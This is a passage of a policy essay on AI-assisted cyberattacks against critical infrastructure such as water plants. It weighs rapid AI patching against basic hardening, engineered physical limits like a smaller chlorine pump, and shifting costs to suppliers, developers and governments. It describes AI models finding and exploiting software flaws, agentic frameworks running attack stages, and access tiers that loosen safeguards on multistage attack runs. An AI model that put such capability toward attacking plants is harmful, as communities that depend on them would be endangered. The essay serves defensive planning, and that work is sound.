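The signatories' replies mostly concern how defenders should use AI. SpecterOps (2026), a security company, agrees that more defenders need frontier models but says that access also requires authorisation, safeguards and people accountable for important decisions. It discloses that it belongs to an OpenAI partner programme. Peterson explains in *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that his company, Sophos, signed because it sees cyber defence as a shared responsibility.

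A better reply is that some of the advice, such as tightening access controls and replacing old systems, earns an AI developer little or nothing. The letter also recommends cheaper models for most of the scanning, and Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to start with models already on general sale, including those of other companies. The commercial interest is therefore a stronger reason to doubt how much AI the remedy needs than to dismiss the warning.

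Organisations with nothing to sell agree that there is little time. On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that frontier AI would transform attack and defence within months, not years, according to VPN Central's *Five Eyes Agencies Warn AI Is Shrinking the Window to Stop Cyberattacks* (2026). *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that time is short and recommends building AI deeply into collective defence. Goldstein expects rivals to copy the skill within months and efforts to contain it to fail. He is less detached than the agencies, since he advises an investor in security companies and quotes one of its partners. He also takes most of his facts about the model from Anthropic. Other outside experts agreed that the model's abilities matter, though not all accepted the most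 alarming claims, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

### From software flaws to a plant

All three premises are about software and the time it takes to repair. The conclusion that the water supply is in danger also requires that the flawed software runs somewhere in the plant, that an attacker can reach it there, and that controlling it lets the attacker stop or alter the service. Anthropic's launch announcement says little about this beyond noting that software keeps power grids and banks running and has always contained bugs. The August letter doesn't describe how an attack on a water plant would work.

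Suppose the imaginary water plant's outer firewall had run OpenBSD. Before the patch, an attacker could have crashed it repeatedly, cutting off the office's internet connection and the engineers' remote access. The PLC would still have read the chlorine sensor and adjusted the pump, and the crash alone would not have given the attacker access to the sensor or the pump.

Carlini and colleagues report a more serious case, in which Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that gave complete control of a file server to someone with no account on it. A flaw like that could let an attacker into a utility's office network, which would be enough to interrupt service if the company responded by shutting down, as Colonial Pipeline did. To cause specific physical damage, an attacker would also need knowledge of the plant.

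Experts told Axios that AI greatly reduces the time hackers need to learn how the systems that run machinery work, which would help fill this gap. If they are right, that matters more to a waterworks than any browser flaw, but neither the launch announcement nor the letter contains evidence for it. In tests Anthropic published at launch, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours, but failed to complete one on a simulated industrial system. Epoch AI notes that the version released to partners later completed an industrial simulation in three of ten attempts.

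The letter also describes a danger that doesn't depend on new flaws. It lists existing weaknesses such as excessive permissions, bad configuration and weak authentication, the kind of weakness that attackers used against the Unitronics controllers. AI could make these weaknesses easier to find and exploit at thousands of sites. That would be a serious change for small utilities, but the flaws found in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are hardly evidence for it, and finding new flaws in code would not fix the problem.

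On 8 October, six months after the Glasswing launch, Anthropic (2026) said that the project's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. It started a separate programme, with engineers working on site, for the operational technology behind power grids, water systems and transport. This suggests that the company did not expect better software alone to protect these systems.

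## The case for fixing known weaknesses and limiting physical damage first

Many government defenders and OT specialists draw a different conclusion from the same models. They say attackers who use AI still get in through weaknesses that owners have known about for years, so owners should do the basic work they have put off. People who run or protect plants often add that a plant can't keep up in a race to find and patch software flaws. They would rather limit the physical harm a successful attack can do.

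### Familiar ways in

On 30 November 2026 CISA warned about agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model carry out stages of a cyberattack by itself. CISA had already responded to numerous incidents involving them, some at critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), these programs let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes, but the techniques and the vulnerabilities they target are the same as before. CISA recommends measures that would have been familiar ten years ago: taking equipment off the internet, installing patches promptly, using logins that a deceptive email can't capture, giving each account only the access it needs, and segmenting networks.

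Other officials say much the same. Earlier, after an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, CISA's head of cybersecurity, Nick Andersen, argued that the basics of defence still apply while the "scope, scale and velocity" of attacks change (Kauffman, *CISA executive warns OT sector*). Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's Cyber Division told a conference in September that the measures that could have stopped past attacks will also stop those of the next 18 months (Geller, *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*, 2026).

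Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September but found none of the exploited weaknesses "new or novel", as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The NCSC believes AI leaves organisations that neglect the basics with less margin for error.

Two security practitioners also point to existing weaknesses. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, said AI lowers the time, cost and expertise needed to exploit them (Sabin, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, 2026). Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace listed old problems that remain, including exposed operational technology and systems that owners can't simply switch off.

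The NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026 give this view some support. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88 per cent of incidents among large organisations began through a public-facing application, a phishing message, a misused account or a remote-access service. An attacker can break into a public-facing application through a flaw nobody knew about, so the figure doesn't mean that 88 per cent of incidents came from known weaknesses. Owners can still use it to decide which entry points to close or guard, whatever flaw turns up next.

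### Doubts about Mythos Preview

Some sceptics doubt that Mythos Preview was much of an advance. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, would almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until outsiders can verify them. Several outsiders have tried to reproduce the model's findings with smaller or older models.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the best-known attempt to reproduce Anthropic's showcased findings with small or cheap models. Fort's company, AISLE, competes with Anthropic, as it runs its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. He gave eight models, most of them open-weight, code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, including the smallest model, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model reconstructed it completely,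 while another classified the same code as robust.

Fort acknowledges that this was an easier task than Anthropic's, because he had already picked out the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it. After he published, a reader gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model reported a flaw there too. Fort then ran six models on the repaired code three times each. Only one was right every time, and three wrongly reported a flaw every time. A model that flags both the broken code and the repair is little use to a maintainer unless something else checks its reports.

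Later tests gave the models less help. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple program built around small models can scan a whole codebase with no hint about where to look, and that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed new flaws it found. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's program on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both appeared to miss the known FreeBSD flaw at first, but a second run complicated that result. In *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, a researcher reproduced Mythos findings and found new zero-days with Claude Opus 4.6, a cheaper Claude model and an open-weight one. The researcher credits the workflow around the model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that when Vidoc, another security company, tried to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 succeeded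 in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

Sceptics also dispute the evidence on exploits. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the Firefox test's headline figure, a 72 per cent full success rate. Nearly all the successful exploits used two flaws, and the rate was 4.4 per cent without them.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered AISLE directly, but its launch material contains part of an answer. Carlini and colleagues had already advised defenders to start with generally available models, and the sharpest contrast they drew with an older model was in writing exploits. Fort concedes that none of his models came up with the method Mythos Preview used to complete its FreeBSD exploit, and he thinks this kind of step sets Mythos Preview apart. Another essay on the same forum, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overstated?*, adds that the small models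 in AISLE's first test had very detailed context. The sceptics have made a fairly good case that finding many such flaws doesn't require Mythos Preview, but they haven't shown the same for exploiting them.

This shouldn't reassure operators much, because if cheap models can do a good part of the work, attackers have had some of the skill since before April, and Anthropic delayed them less by withholding one model than proponents of the emergency argument assume. The NCSC says attacks have become cheaper largely because attackers can combine freely available frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Similarly, after examining 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that skill in directing tools and models together, or orchestration, now distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

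### Why plants cannot move at software speed

Suppose a supplier announces a flaw in the imaginary water plant's PLC in March and releases a patch in May. Installing the patch means restarting the PLC, and nothing regulates the chlorine during the restart. The engineers first test the new software on a spare PLC to check that it reads the same sensors, keeps the same timing and still communicates with the operator's screen. Then they wait for the October outage, when a neighbouring works can supply the town. The flaw stays open for seven months even though everyone has done their job.

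Many plants are worse off. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can’t Patch a Running Plant* describes SCADA servers that still run Windows XP, controllers with software from 2009, and maintenance windows that come months apart or once a year. The Alliance, an industry body, generally recommends preparing for continuous patching, but it accepts that such plants can't do this.

Using AI to search for flaws will probably add to the backlog. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as researchers uncover previously unnoticed flaws, according to The Record. A plant with one outage a year can install ten patches during it almost as easily as one, if they arrive in time. But the engineers have to test all ten, and any patch that arrives just after the outage has to wait nearly a year.

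Security tools can themselves disrupt a plant. A scanner sends messages to every address on a network to find out which devices respond, and some industrial devices crash when they receive messages they weren't designed for. Plants therefore often rely on monitoring equipment that only listens to network traffic. Automatic repair is even riskier. An office tool that detects an infected computer can cut it off the network, but if the computer is running a treatment process, disconnecting it may stop the water. Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate made this point about a military base's water supply, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*. Andersen likewise wants people to stay involved in such decisions.

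It is also unclear how well the new tools work on plant equipment. When the OT security company Dragos joined Project Glasswing, it said that developers had built and tested most AI flaw-finding tools on IT systems. It described Mythos Preview as a new tool for an established practice, "not a substitute for it". Dragos has a commercial interest in this view because it sells that practice, but it also offered to test the model on its own products and share what it learned.

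Larger improvements have to wait for funding. Robert Lee, the founder of Dragos, told Cyber Daily that most companies know things are changing but still spend one planning cycle getting a project into the next year's budget, and the project then takes two years. A company that reacted to the Glasswing launch on that schedule might finish in 2029.

These limits don't justify every delay, because they apply most strongly to controllers and the servers that run a process. Operators can usually update office computers and remote-access equipment much sooner, and attackers entered through such systems in Ukraine in 2015 and at Colonial Pipeline.

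### What to do until the outage

CISA advises owners who can't patch soon to consider removing the equipment or using compensating controls, which lower the risk from a flaw while it remains. At the water plant, these controls have to last from March to October.

The engineers begin by tracing every route to the PLC, including remote connections that the security staff may not know about. They set a firewall so that only the operator's server and one maintenance computer can reach it. If the PLC has a key switch that blocks changes to its program, they turn the switch and lock away the key. They also remove the direct connection used by the vendor's technicians. Dimachkie recommends routing the technicians' sessions through an intermediary that enters the password without revealing it, records the session and lets staff end it immediately. Then someone tests the firewall by trying to reach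 the PLC from the billing office.

The flaw remains, and an attacker who takes over the maintenance computer can still use it. But the attacker now needs that computer, whereas before, any machine on the network might have been enough. The Cloud Security Alliance considers a flat network, one without such divisions, the most dangerous risk in OT because one exploit can give an attacker access to everything.

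Gary Barlet of Illumio made a similar argument in August, in response to a US warning about AI-assisted attacks on Siemens controllers. He wants small utilities to get help with containing intruders and keeping services running, as well as with keeping intruders out, according to SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*. Illumio sells segmentation products, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the National Security Agency, which has no such interest, also recommends layered protection for old OT, on the assumption that an attacker may already be inside.

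### Putting the worst outcomes out of reach

Compensating controls lower the chance that an attack succeeds, while cyber-informed engineering reduces the loss if one does. Engineers design the plant so that even a successful digital attack can't cause the worst physical outcomes. Idaho National Laboratory has promoted this idea for more than a decade. Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, describes the laboratory's method: identify the functions that must not fail, work out how the plant delivers them, and engineer the most catastrophic failures "out of digital reach". He argues that the most important functions shouldn't depend entirely on defeating attackers who have AI, though he doesn't propose disconnecting plants wholesale.

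Chlorine dosing at the water plant is a simple example, though the figures here are invented. The engineers start by naming the worst outcome, which is sending out water with enough chlorine to hurt people. They decide that the water must never contain more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The normal dose is 1 milligram per litre.

Next they trace how a digital command could cause that outcome. The dose depends on three quantities:

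**dose (milligrams per litre) = pump output (litres per hour) × strength of the chlorine solution (grams per litre) ÷ water flow (cubic metres per hour)**

The solution contains 100 grams of chlorine per litre. Water flows at 100 cubic metres per hour by day and 50 at night, so the normal daytime dose needs a pump output of only 1 litre per hour, but the installed pump can deliver 20. An attacker who controls the PLC can run the pump at its full 20 litres per hour. An attacker who can only make the sensor read zero can get the same result, because the PLC will then raise the output. An upper limit in the PLC's program doesn't help against someone who can rewrite the program, and the alarm on the operator's screen depends on the same PLC.

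The engineers then look for a physical limit that no command can change. The largest output that keeps the night-time dose at or below 4 milligrams is 4 × 50 ÷ 100, or 2 litres per hour, so they fit a smaller pump that can't exceed that rate.

| Pump's greatest output | Highest dose by day | Highest dose at night |
|---|---|---|
| 20 litres per hour | 20 mg per litre | 40 mg per litre |
| 2 litres per hour | 2 mg per litre | 4 mg per litre |

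The calculation has a gap, because an attacker who could also slow the main water pumps would raise the dose again. The engineers therefore wire a flow switch directly into the dosing pump's power supply, with no connection to the PLC, to cut the power if the flow drops below 50 cubic metres per hour. They must also make sure nobody refills the tank with a stronger solution.

The smaller pump can't deliver 3 milligrams per litre at the daytime flow, so if dirty river water ever requires that dose, someone has to go to the plant and start a second pump by hand. This is less convenient for the plant's operators, but it also prevents an attacker from raising the dose that high remotely.

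The pump limit also doesn't prevent the opposite attack, in which someone stops the chlorine and sends out undisinfected water. Storage time and manual testing can protect against this. Suppose treated water takes six hours to pass through a storage tank before it reaches the first customer, and staff manually test the water entering the tank every four hours. In the worst case, they notice four hours after the dosing stops, which leaves two hours to close the outlet valve by hand. The test kit has to be independent of the plant's network, and staff have to do the test even when the screen looks normal.

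Closing the valve protects customers from bad water but may leave them without water. Physical barriers are much better at preventing injury and broken equipment than at keeping a service running. To keep running, plants usually switch to manual operation, as the Ukrainian companies did in 2015, but few can sustain it for long. In a survey by SANS, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cites the survey in a November report on AI and infrastructure, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). An operator that counts manual operation as its barrier should find out how many days its staff can sustain it.

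Steffenson argues that redesign is becoming better value as monitoring, analysts and incident response get more expensive. He gives no figures, and the value must vary widely between projects. A smaller dosing pump is cheap, but rebuilding a large substation is the kind of project that Lee says takes years. The need for redesign does seem to be growing. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports Dragos's finding that in 2025 several state-aligned groups had begun mapping control loops, taking configuration and alarm files to learn how a process behaves. That knowledge makes a plant less safe if it relied on attackers not understanding its process, but it doesn't weaken a physical limit.

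### Old weaknesses, new urgency

If AI mainly makes old weaknesses easier to exploit, the owners of systems that still have them have the most to worry about. This is the main objection to treating AI as nothing new, and much of the evidence for it comes from officials and practitioners who themselves prioritize basic security measures.

Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, explains in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) how the danger can grow without any new technique. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to crude automated scans. AI agents make it cheap to examine an ordinary organisation's forgotten websites and old software closely, he says, so obscurity no longer protects it. OT had a similar protection because its specialised equipment took expertise and effort to attack. According to experts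 interviewed for Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026), AI is removing that protection. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an OT security company, told Axios that attackers once had to obtain a controller or pore over its manuals before they could target it successfully.

AI can make fixing a known weakness much more urgent by making attacks more frequent, even if the weakness, the technique and the remedy stay the same. Suppose a small pumping station has a PLC open to the internet with a default password. A serious attack is attempted once every 50 years, succeeds nine times in ten, and costs $500,000 when it does. The expected loss is $9,000 a year. If AI makes small targets worth attacking and attempts come once every five years, the expected loss rises to $90,000 a year. Taking the PLC off the internet would prevent nearly all of that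 loss, so each week of delay now costs about $1,700, up from about $170.

Defenders also have less time to react. The FBI has seen attackers using one AI framework go from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026).

Most people who want to fix known weaknesses first accept that AI makes the threat more urgent. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says that AI has not invented new ways to attack, but that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities at a scale and pace once unimaginable (Professional Security, *Comment on NCSC ‘unprecedented’ review*). The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years and calls for urgent investment (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). Those who put the basics first argue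 that the urgent work is what owners already know how to do, and that rushing the wrong work can do harm. An untested patch, for example, may shut down a plant just as an attack would.

Faster attacks also reduce the value of measures that depend on a quick human decision. Roth notes that an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. Removing an exposed device, dividing a network or fitting a smaller pump protects the plant without anyone having to respond. Roth recommends withdrawing every service, connection and feature that people don't need.

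This reply seems right to me as far as the order of work goes, but it doesn't justify the old timetable.

Owners have heard the same advice for years, and many haven't followed it. John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells automated security, told Axios that guidance and advisories alone won't keep pace with attackers while defenders wait for budget cycles and legislation.

This view and the emergency view agree on most practical points. In its November alert, CISA asks owners for much the same measures as those in the August open letter, including compensating controls where a patch isn't feasible. The Cloud Security Alliance describes its framework for plants as mostly "fixing the basics — fast". Anthropic acknowledges that the bottleneck in Glasswing is now disclosing, verifying and patching flaws, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*.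 When the company started its programme for operational technology in October, it said that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", as Constantin reported in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (2026).

ERP Today and Steffenson differ over how an owner should spend its time and money. ERP Today warns that security chiefs who aren't already trying out AI tools are creating a gap they may never close. Steffenson would spend more of the money on making the worst failures impossible, and thinks Glasswing may give defenders more time without changing the underlying contest. A large bank that writes its own software may well need to start with the AI tools. A small water company with an exposed PLC gains more from disconnecting it. That doesn't require a frontier model, but it does require someone with the time, and John Watters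 of the security company iCounter told SC Media that a typical small utility has one IT person covering everything from email to the PLCs.

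## The case for putting the burden on suppliers, AI developers and governments

Many small utilities have no staff free to follow either set of advice. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, quotes James Lewis, a cyber policy researcher, on the water utilities of one large US state. Many have about a dozen employees, and "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time".

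On this view, operators are the people least able to act on a warning. Equipment suppliers choose the insecure settings, AI developers build the new capability, and only governments can compel protection or pay for it on a large scale.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For many weaknesses in plant equipment, that is the supplier. Suppose a supplier has sold 5,000 controllers with the same factory password. For $200,000, or $40 per controller, it could have changed the setup software to require a new password during installation. Having technicians change the passwords afterward would cost owners $400 per controller, or $2 million in total, and owners who never heard of the problem would do nothing. Unitronics made this kind of change in December 2023, but only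 after attackers had started taking over its controllers.

The case for government action is that a utility bears only part of the loss from an attack. Suppose one attack in 20 years succeeds against a waterworks, costing the utility $400,000 and the rest of the town $3.6 million. The expected yearly loss is $20,000 for the utility and $200,000 for the town as a whole. Network segmentation that costs $50,000 a year and stops nearly all such attacks would save the town money overall, but the utility would spend more than it saved. If AI doubles the number of successful attacks, the utility's expected loss rises to $40,000 a year, which is still less than the cost of segmentation. A competent manager could therefore believe the warnings about AI and still reject the project, but a subsidy or a legal duty would change that decision.

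A similar argument applies to developers, because a model that makes attacks more frequent adds to the losses of companies that never bought it. But it is hard to establish which developer should pay for those losses, since several have comparable models, attackers also use open-weight ones, and a water company could rarely show whose model had raised its risk. This weakens the case for making one developer liable more than the case for asking all of them to contribute.

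### Equipment suppliers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, places the broadest legal duty on suppliers. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device, including PLCs. Fines for breaking its main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the act as adopted, the duties most relevant here take effect on two dates.

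| From | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, and tell affected users |
| 11 December 2027 | Sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years |

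The United States has relied more on persuasion. CISA's 2024 Secure by Design pledge is voluntary and covers business software but not physical products. In CISA's new strategy, acting director Nick Andersen also appeals to vendors and manufacturers, as well as operators, "to act now", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*.

Rules for new products will be slow to improve security at old plants. If a plant replaces a fifteenth of its controllers each year, only a fifth of them will meet the European requirements by the end of 2030, three years after the main duties begin. For remote-access equipment with a five-year life, the share would be three-fifths. The law should therefore improve remote-access equipment, a usual way in for attackers, much sooner than the controllers behind it. The reporting duty also covers products that manufacturers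 sold before December 2027, so the owner of an old controller should at least find out when attackers are using a flaw in it. None of this helps much in the next year or two, the period that worries the signatories of the August open letter.

Some suppliers have begun using AI to search their own products for flaws. Rockwell Automation, a large maker of industrial controllers, joined Project Glasswing in September and is using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, to look for faster ways to find and fix flaws. Its announcement gives no count of flaws or repairs. Hitachi, which joined in June, says suppliers need to redesign infrastructure systems on the assumption that attacks will happen, though it also sells a service for this purpose. Steffenson draws much the same conclusion.

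### What AI developers have offered

Anthropic has described its support for infrastructure in most detail. Its October programme for OT is called the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program and belongs to a longer-term effort, the Anthropic Cyber Mission. It provides AI models and threat research as well as engineers. The eleven founding partners are:

- the consultancies Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC
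- the security companies CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks
- the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation

A water company does not receive any of this directly. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the partners use the models and engineers to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. This is a sensible route for a utility that has no one to run an AI model but already has a contract with one of the eleven partners. A utility without such a contract gets nothing from the programme for now. Sabin adds that Anthropic did not say who would pay for the computing or whether partners would get the models free, and that it is unclear how partners will test fixes without disrupting service.

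Anthropic is starting the programme with a small group of providers to learn which approaches work, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. The company does not present the programme as a finished answer.

Anthropic's other offers mostly consist of credits for its own models, or permission to use them with fewer restrictions. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes support that began in June for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. In August, Anthropic launched a fund for open-source developers, which ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) puts at $35 million. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out the terms of the three access tiers that Anthropic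 introduced in October.

| Support from Anthropic | Who can receive it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Programme for local and regional governments | US governments below the federal level, possibly including large power and water districts | Up to $15 million in credits overall, and up to $100,000 for a smaller government |
| Defender Advantage Fund | Open-source developers | Credits for fixing flaws and improving security |
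| Cyber Verification Program | Approved security teams, including those of infrastructure operators | The strongest models with fewer blocks on security work |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Companies that serve operators | Models, on-site engineers and threat research |

At $100,000 each, the $15 million would cover 150 small governments, while the United States has tens of thousands of community water systems. By October, though, Anthropic said it had given models and technical support to more than half of US states, which may be able to pass on some of the benefit.

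Larger operators have had to wait too. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Duke Energy and other US power companies spent months asking the government and Anthropic for access before getting it in late summer. They are now testing the models and building them into their defences. Operators can now apply through the lowest of three access tiers, which covers incident investigation and the analysis of flaws, and Anthropic aims to answer within days. Operators that want to test a power grid with the fewest requests blocked need the highest tier, for which Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each applicant.

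The tiers make a large difference. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 50 times on a benchmark of multistage attacks. With no special access, safeguards blocked every run at the first prompt. The model succeeded 4 times with the lowest tier of access and 34 times with the middle tier. An operator with the lowest tier can therefore study a flaw but usually can't use the model to rehearse a whole attack on its own plant. This restriction seems reasonable because an attacker with a stolen login from a small utility would otherwise get the same help.

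OpenAI has committed more money, $1 billion according to Constantin. Johnson reports that both companies have programmes that give businesses and governments free use of their technology for defence. For an operator, the size of either commitment matters less than whether it pays for anything besides AI, such as a technician, a firewall or a spare controller for testing patches.

The developers can at least show that the tools find flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners. But these discoveries also add to the backlog of patches waiting to be installed at plants.

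### Depending on a developer

Operators who accept this help may come to depend on the companies whose products raise the risk. On 12 June, Anthropic unexpectedly suspended all Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5 and another model, Claude Fable 5, while it worked with the US government to restore access, according to Cyber Security News. The partners had not caused this. Political disputes can also interfere with such help. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, it was already in litigation with the US administration, which had designated the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*.

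How much this matters depends on how the operator uses the model. If a supplier used Mythos 5 in May to find a flaw in a controller and then repaired it, the repair still worked in June. A utility that relied on the model to watch its network would have suddenly lost that protection. Operators can reduce the risk by using AI mainly to find and fix weaknesses in advance, and by keeping a monitoring method that works without it. They can also ask a supplier which other model it could switch to.

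The access tiers also raise a privacy concern. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse, and a utility's data may reveal where its systems are vulnerable. Anthropic has promised to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control, which should help large utilities more than small ones.

### What the US government has done

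Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave operators a channel to the government and AI companies. It told the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency and CISA to form a clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws so that participants don't duplicate work, confirms which flaws are real, and decides which repairs should go out first.

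The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, welcomed the use of AI for defence but told S&P Global (2026) that patches and other fixes have to come as fast as the discoveries. The association also runs a programme, with Department of Energy funding, that helps members assess their IT and OT. This may be more useful to a small utility than the clearinghouse because it covers the utility's own systems.

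The order offers little money. It directed the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programmes had funds for applicants developing AI tools to detect flaws. Those grants could pay for building a scanner, but not for the segmentation project in the waterworks example. Every part of the order also depends on Congress having provided the funds.

The executive order requires almost nothing of anyone outside the government. Before Trump signed it, some officials had likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines before sale, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The final text rules out using its provisions on frontier models to create mandatory licensing or approval.

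The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that they can start quickly. The administration announced Gold Eagle six weeks after the order, while the main duties of the European act start three years after its adoption. If the dangerous period is the next year or two, help this year is worth more than a better rule in 2028. But voluntary help works mainly for operators who already want to act and can afford to, so it would not change the decision of the manager who turned down the $50,000 project.

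### Cuts and rehiring at CISA

Small operators have relied on free help from CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. In late August it ended six kinds of free cybersecurity assessment that its regional staff had offered to infrastructure operators. McKay reports that the agency called these services redundant but was also short of staff. In April CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview, although some other agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA in the AI security task force that President Trump announced in October, even though the task force is supposed to coordinate the government's work with infrastructure organisations.

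The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $385 million and about 867 posts from CISA, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. At a Senate hearing on 19 November, Senator Elissa Slotkin said the proposed cuts included the programmes that warn utilities and states of threats, and that CISA had given such warnings in July after identifying a threat to water systems. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, replied that more money does not necessarily mean more security and that he would look for gaps before asking for any. He has a point about spending in general, but the loss of a specific service, the assessments that ended in August, leaves a gap at utilities that can't buy a replacement.

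The administration has also begun to rehire. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the White House said on 25 November that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months. The White House did not say how many staff CISA would then have. Six days earlier, senators had heard that CISA was nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 level. If that figure already included the 200 hires, adding another 400 would leave the agency about 600 people below that level. If it did not, the gap would be about 400. New staff also take time to become useful. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for security clearance in September.

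Nobody has yet measured how the staffing cuts at CISA affected infrastructure security. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported in August that Democratic members of Congress had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to find out. Until the office reports its findings, the case against the cuts rests mostly on the services CISA has stopped providing and the judgement of people who know the agency.

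### Whether help makes operators careless

Operators may neglect security if others pay for it, a problem economists call moral hazard. A utility that expects a federal grant next year has a reason to postpone buying a firewall it could afford now. The worry is strongest for large companies. Colonial Pipeline, for example, could have protected its old remote-access account without public money, and taxpayers have little reason to cover such omissions.

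Attaching conditions to help can deal with much of the risk that it makes operators careless. A government could limit grants to utilities below a certain size and pay only after someone confirms that the utility's controllers are off the public internet. Free assessments carry less of this risk than grants because the operator learns what is wrong but still has to fix it.

Suppliers and developers can also be careless when others bear the losses. According to Constantin, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source software, the second part of its Cyber Mission, sends maintainers reports that no human has checked, and the company caps its liability at $1,000. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, so these terms may be fair to them. But if a mistaken report leads to a bad patch that stops a plant, the plant's owner and customers bear nearly all the cost.

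Shifting the burden would still leave operators some work that can't be done remotely. A better default password would have stopped many of the Unitronics attacks, and so would disconnecting the controllers from the internet. But only someone with authority over the plant can disconnect them, after checking what else uses the connection. If the utility can't spare such a person, a government could pay a technician to do it with the operator's consent.

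## Whether current models can attack industrial control systems in tests

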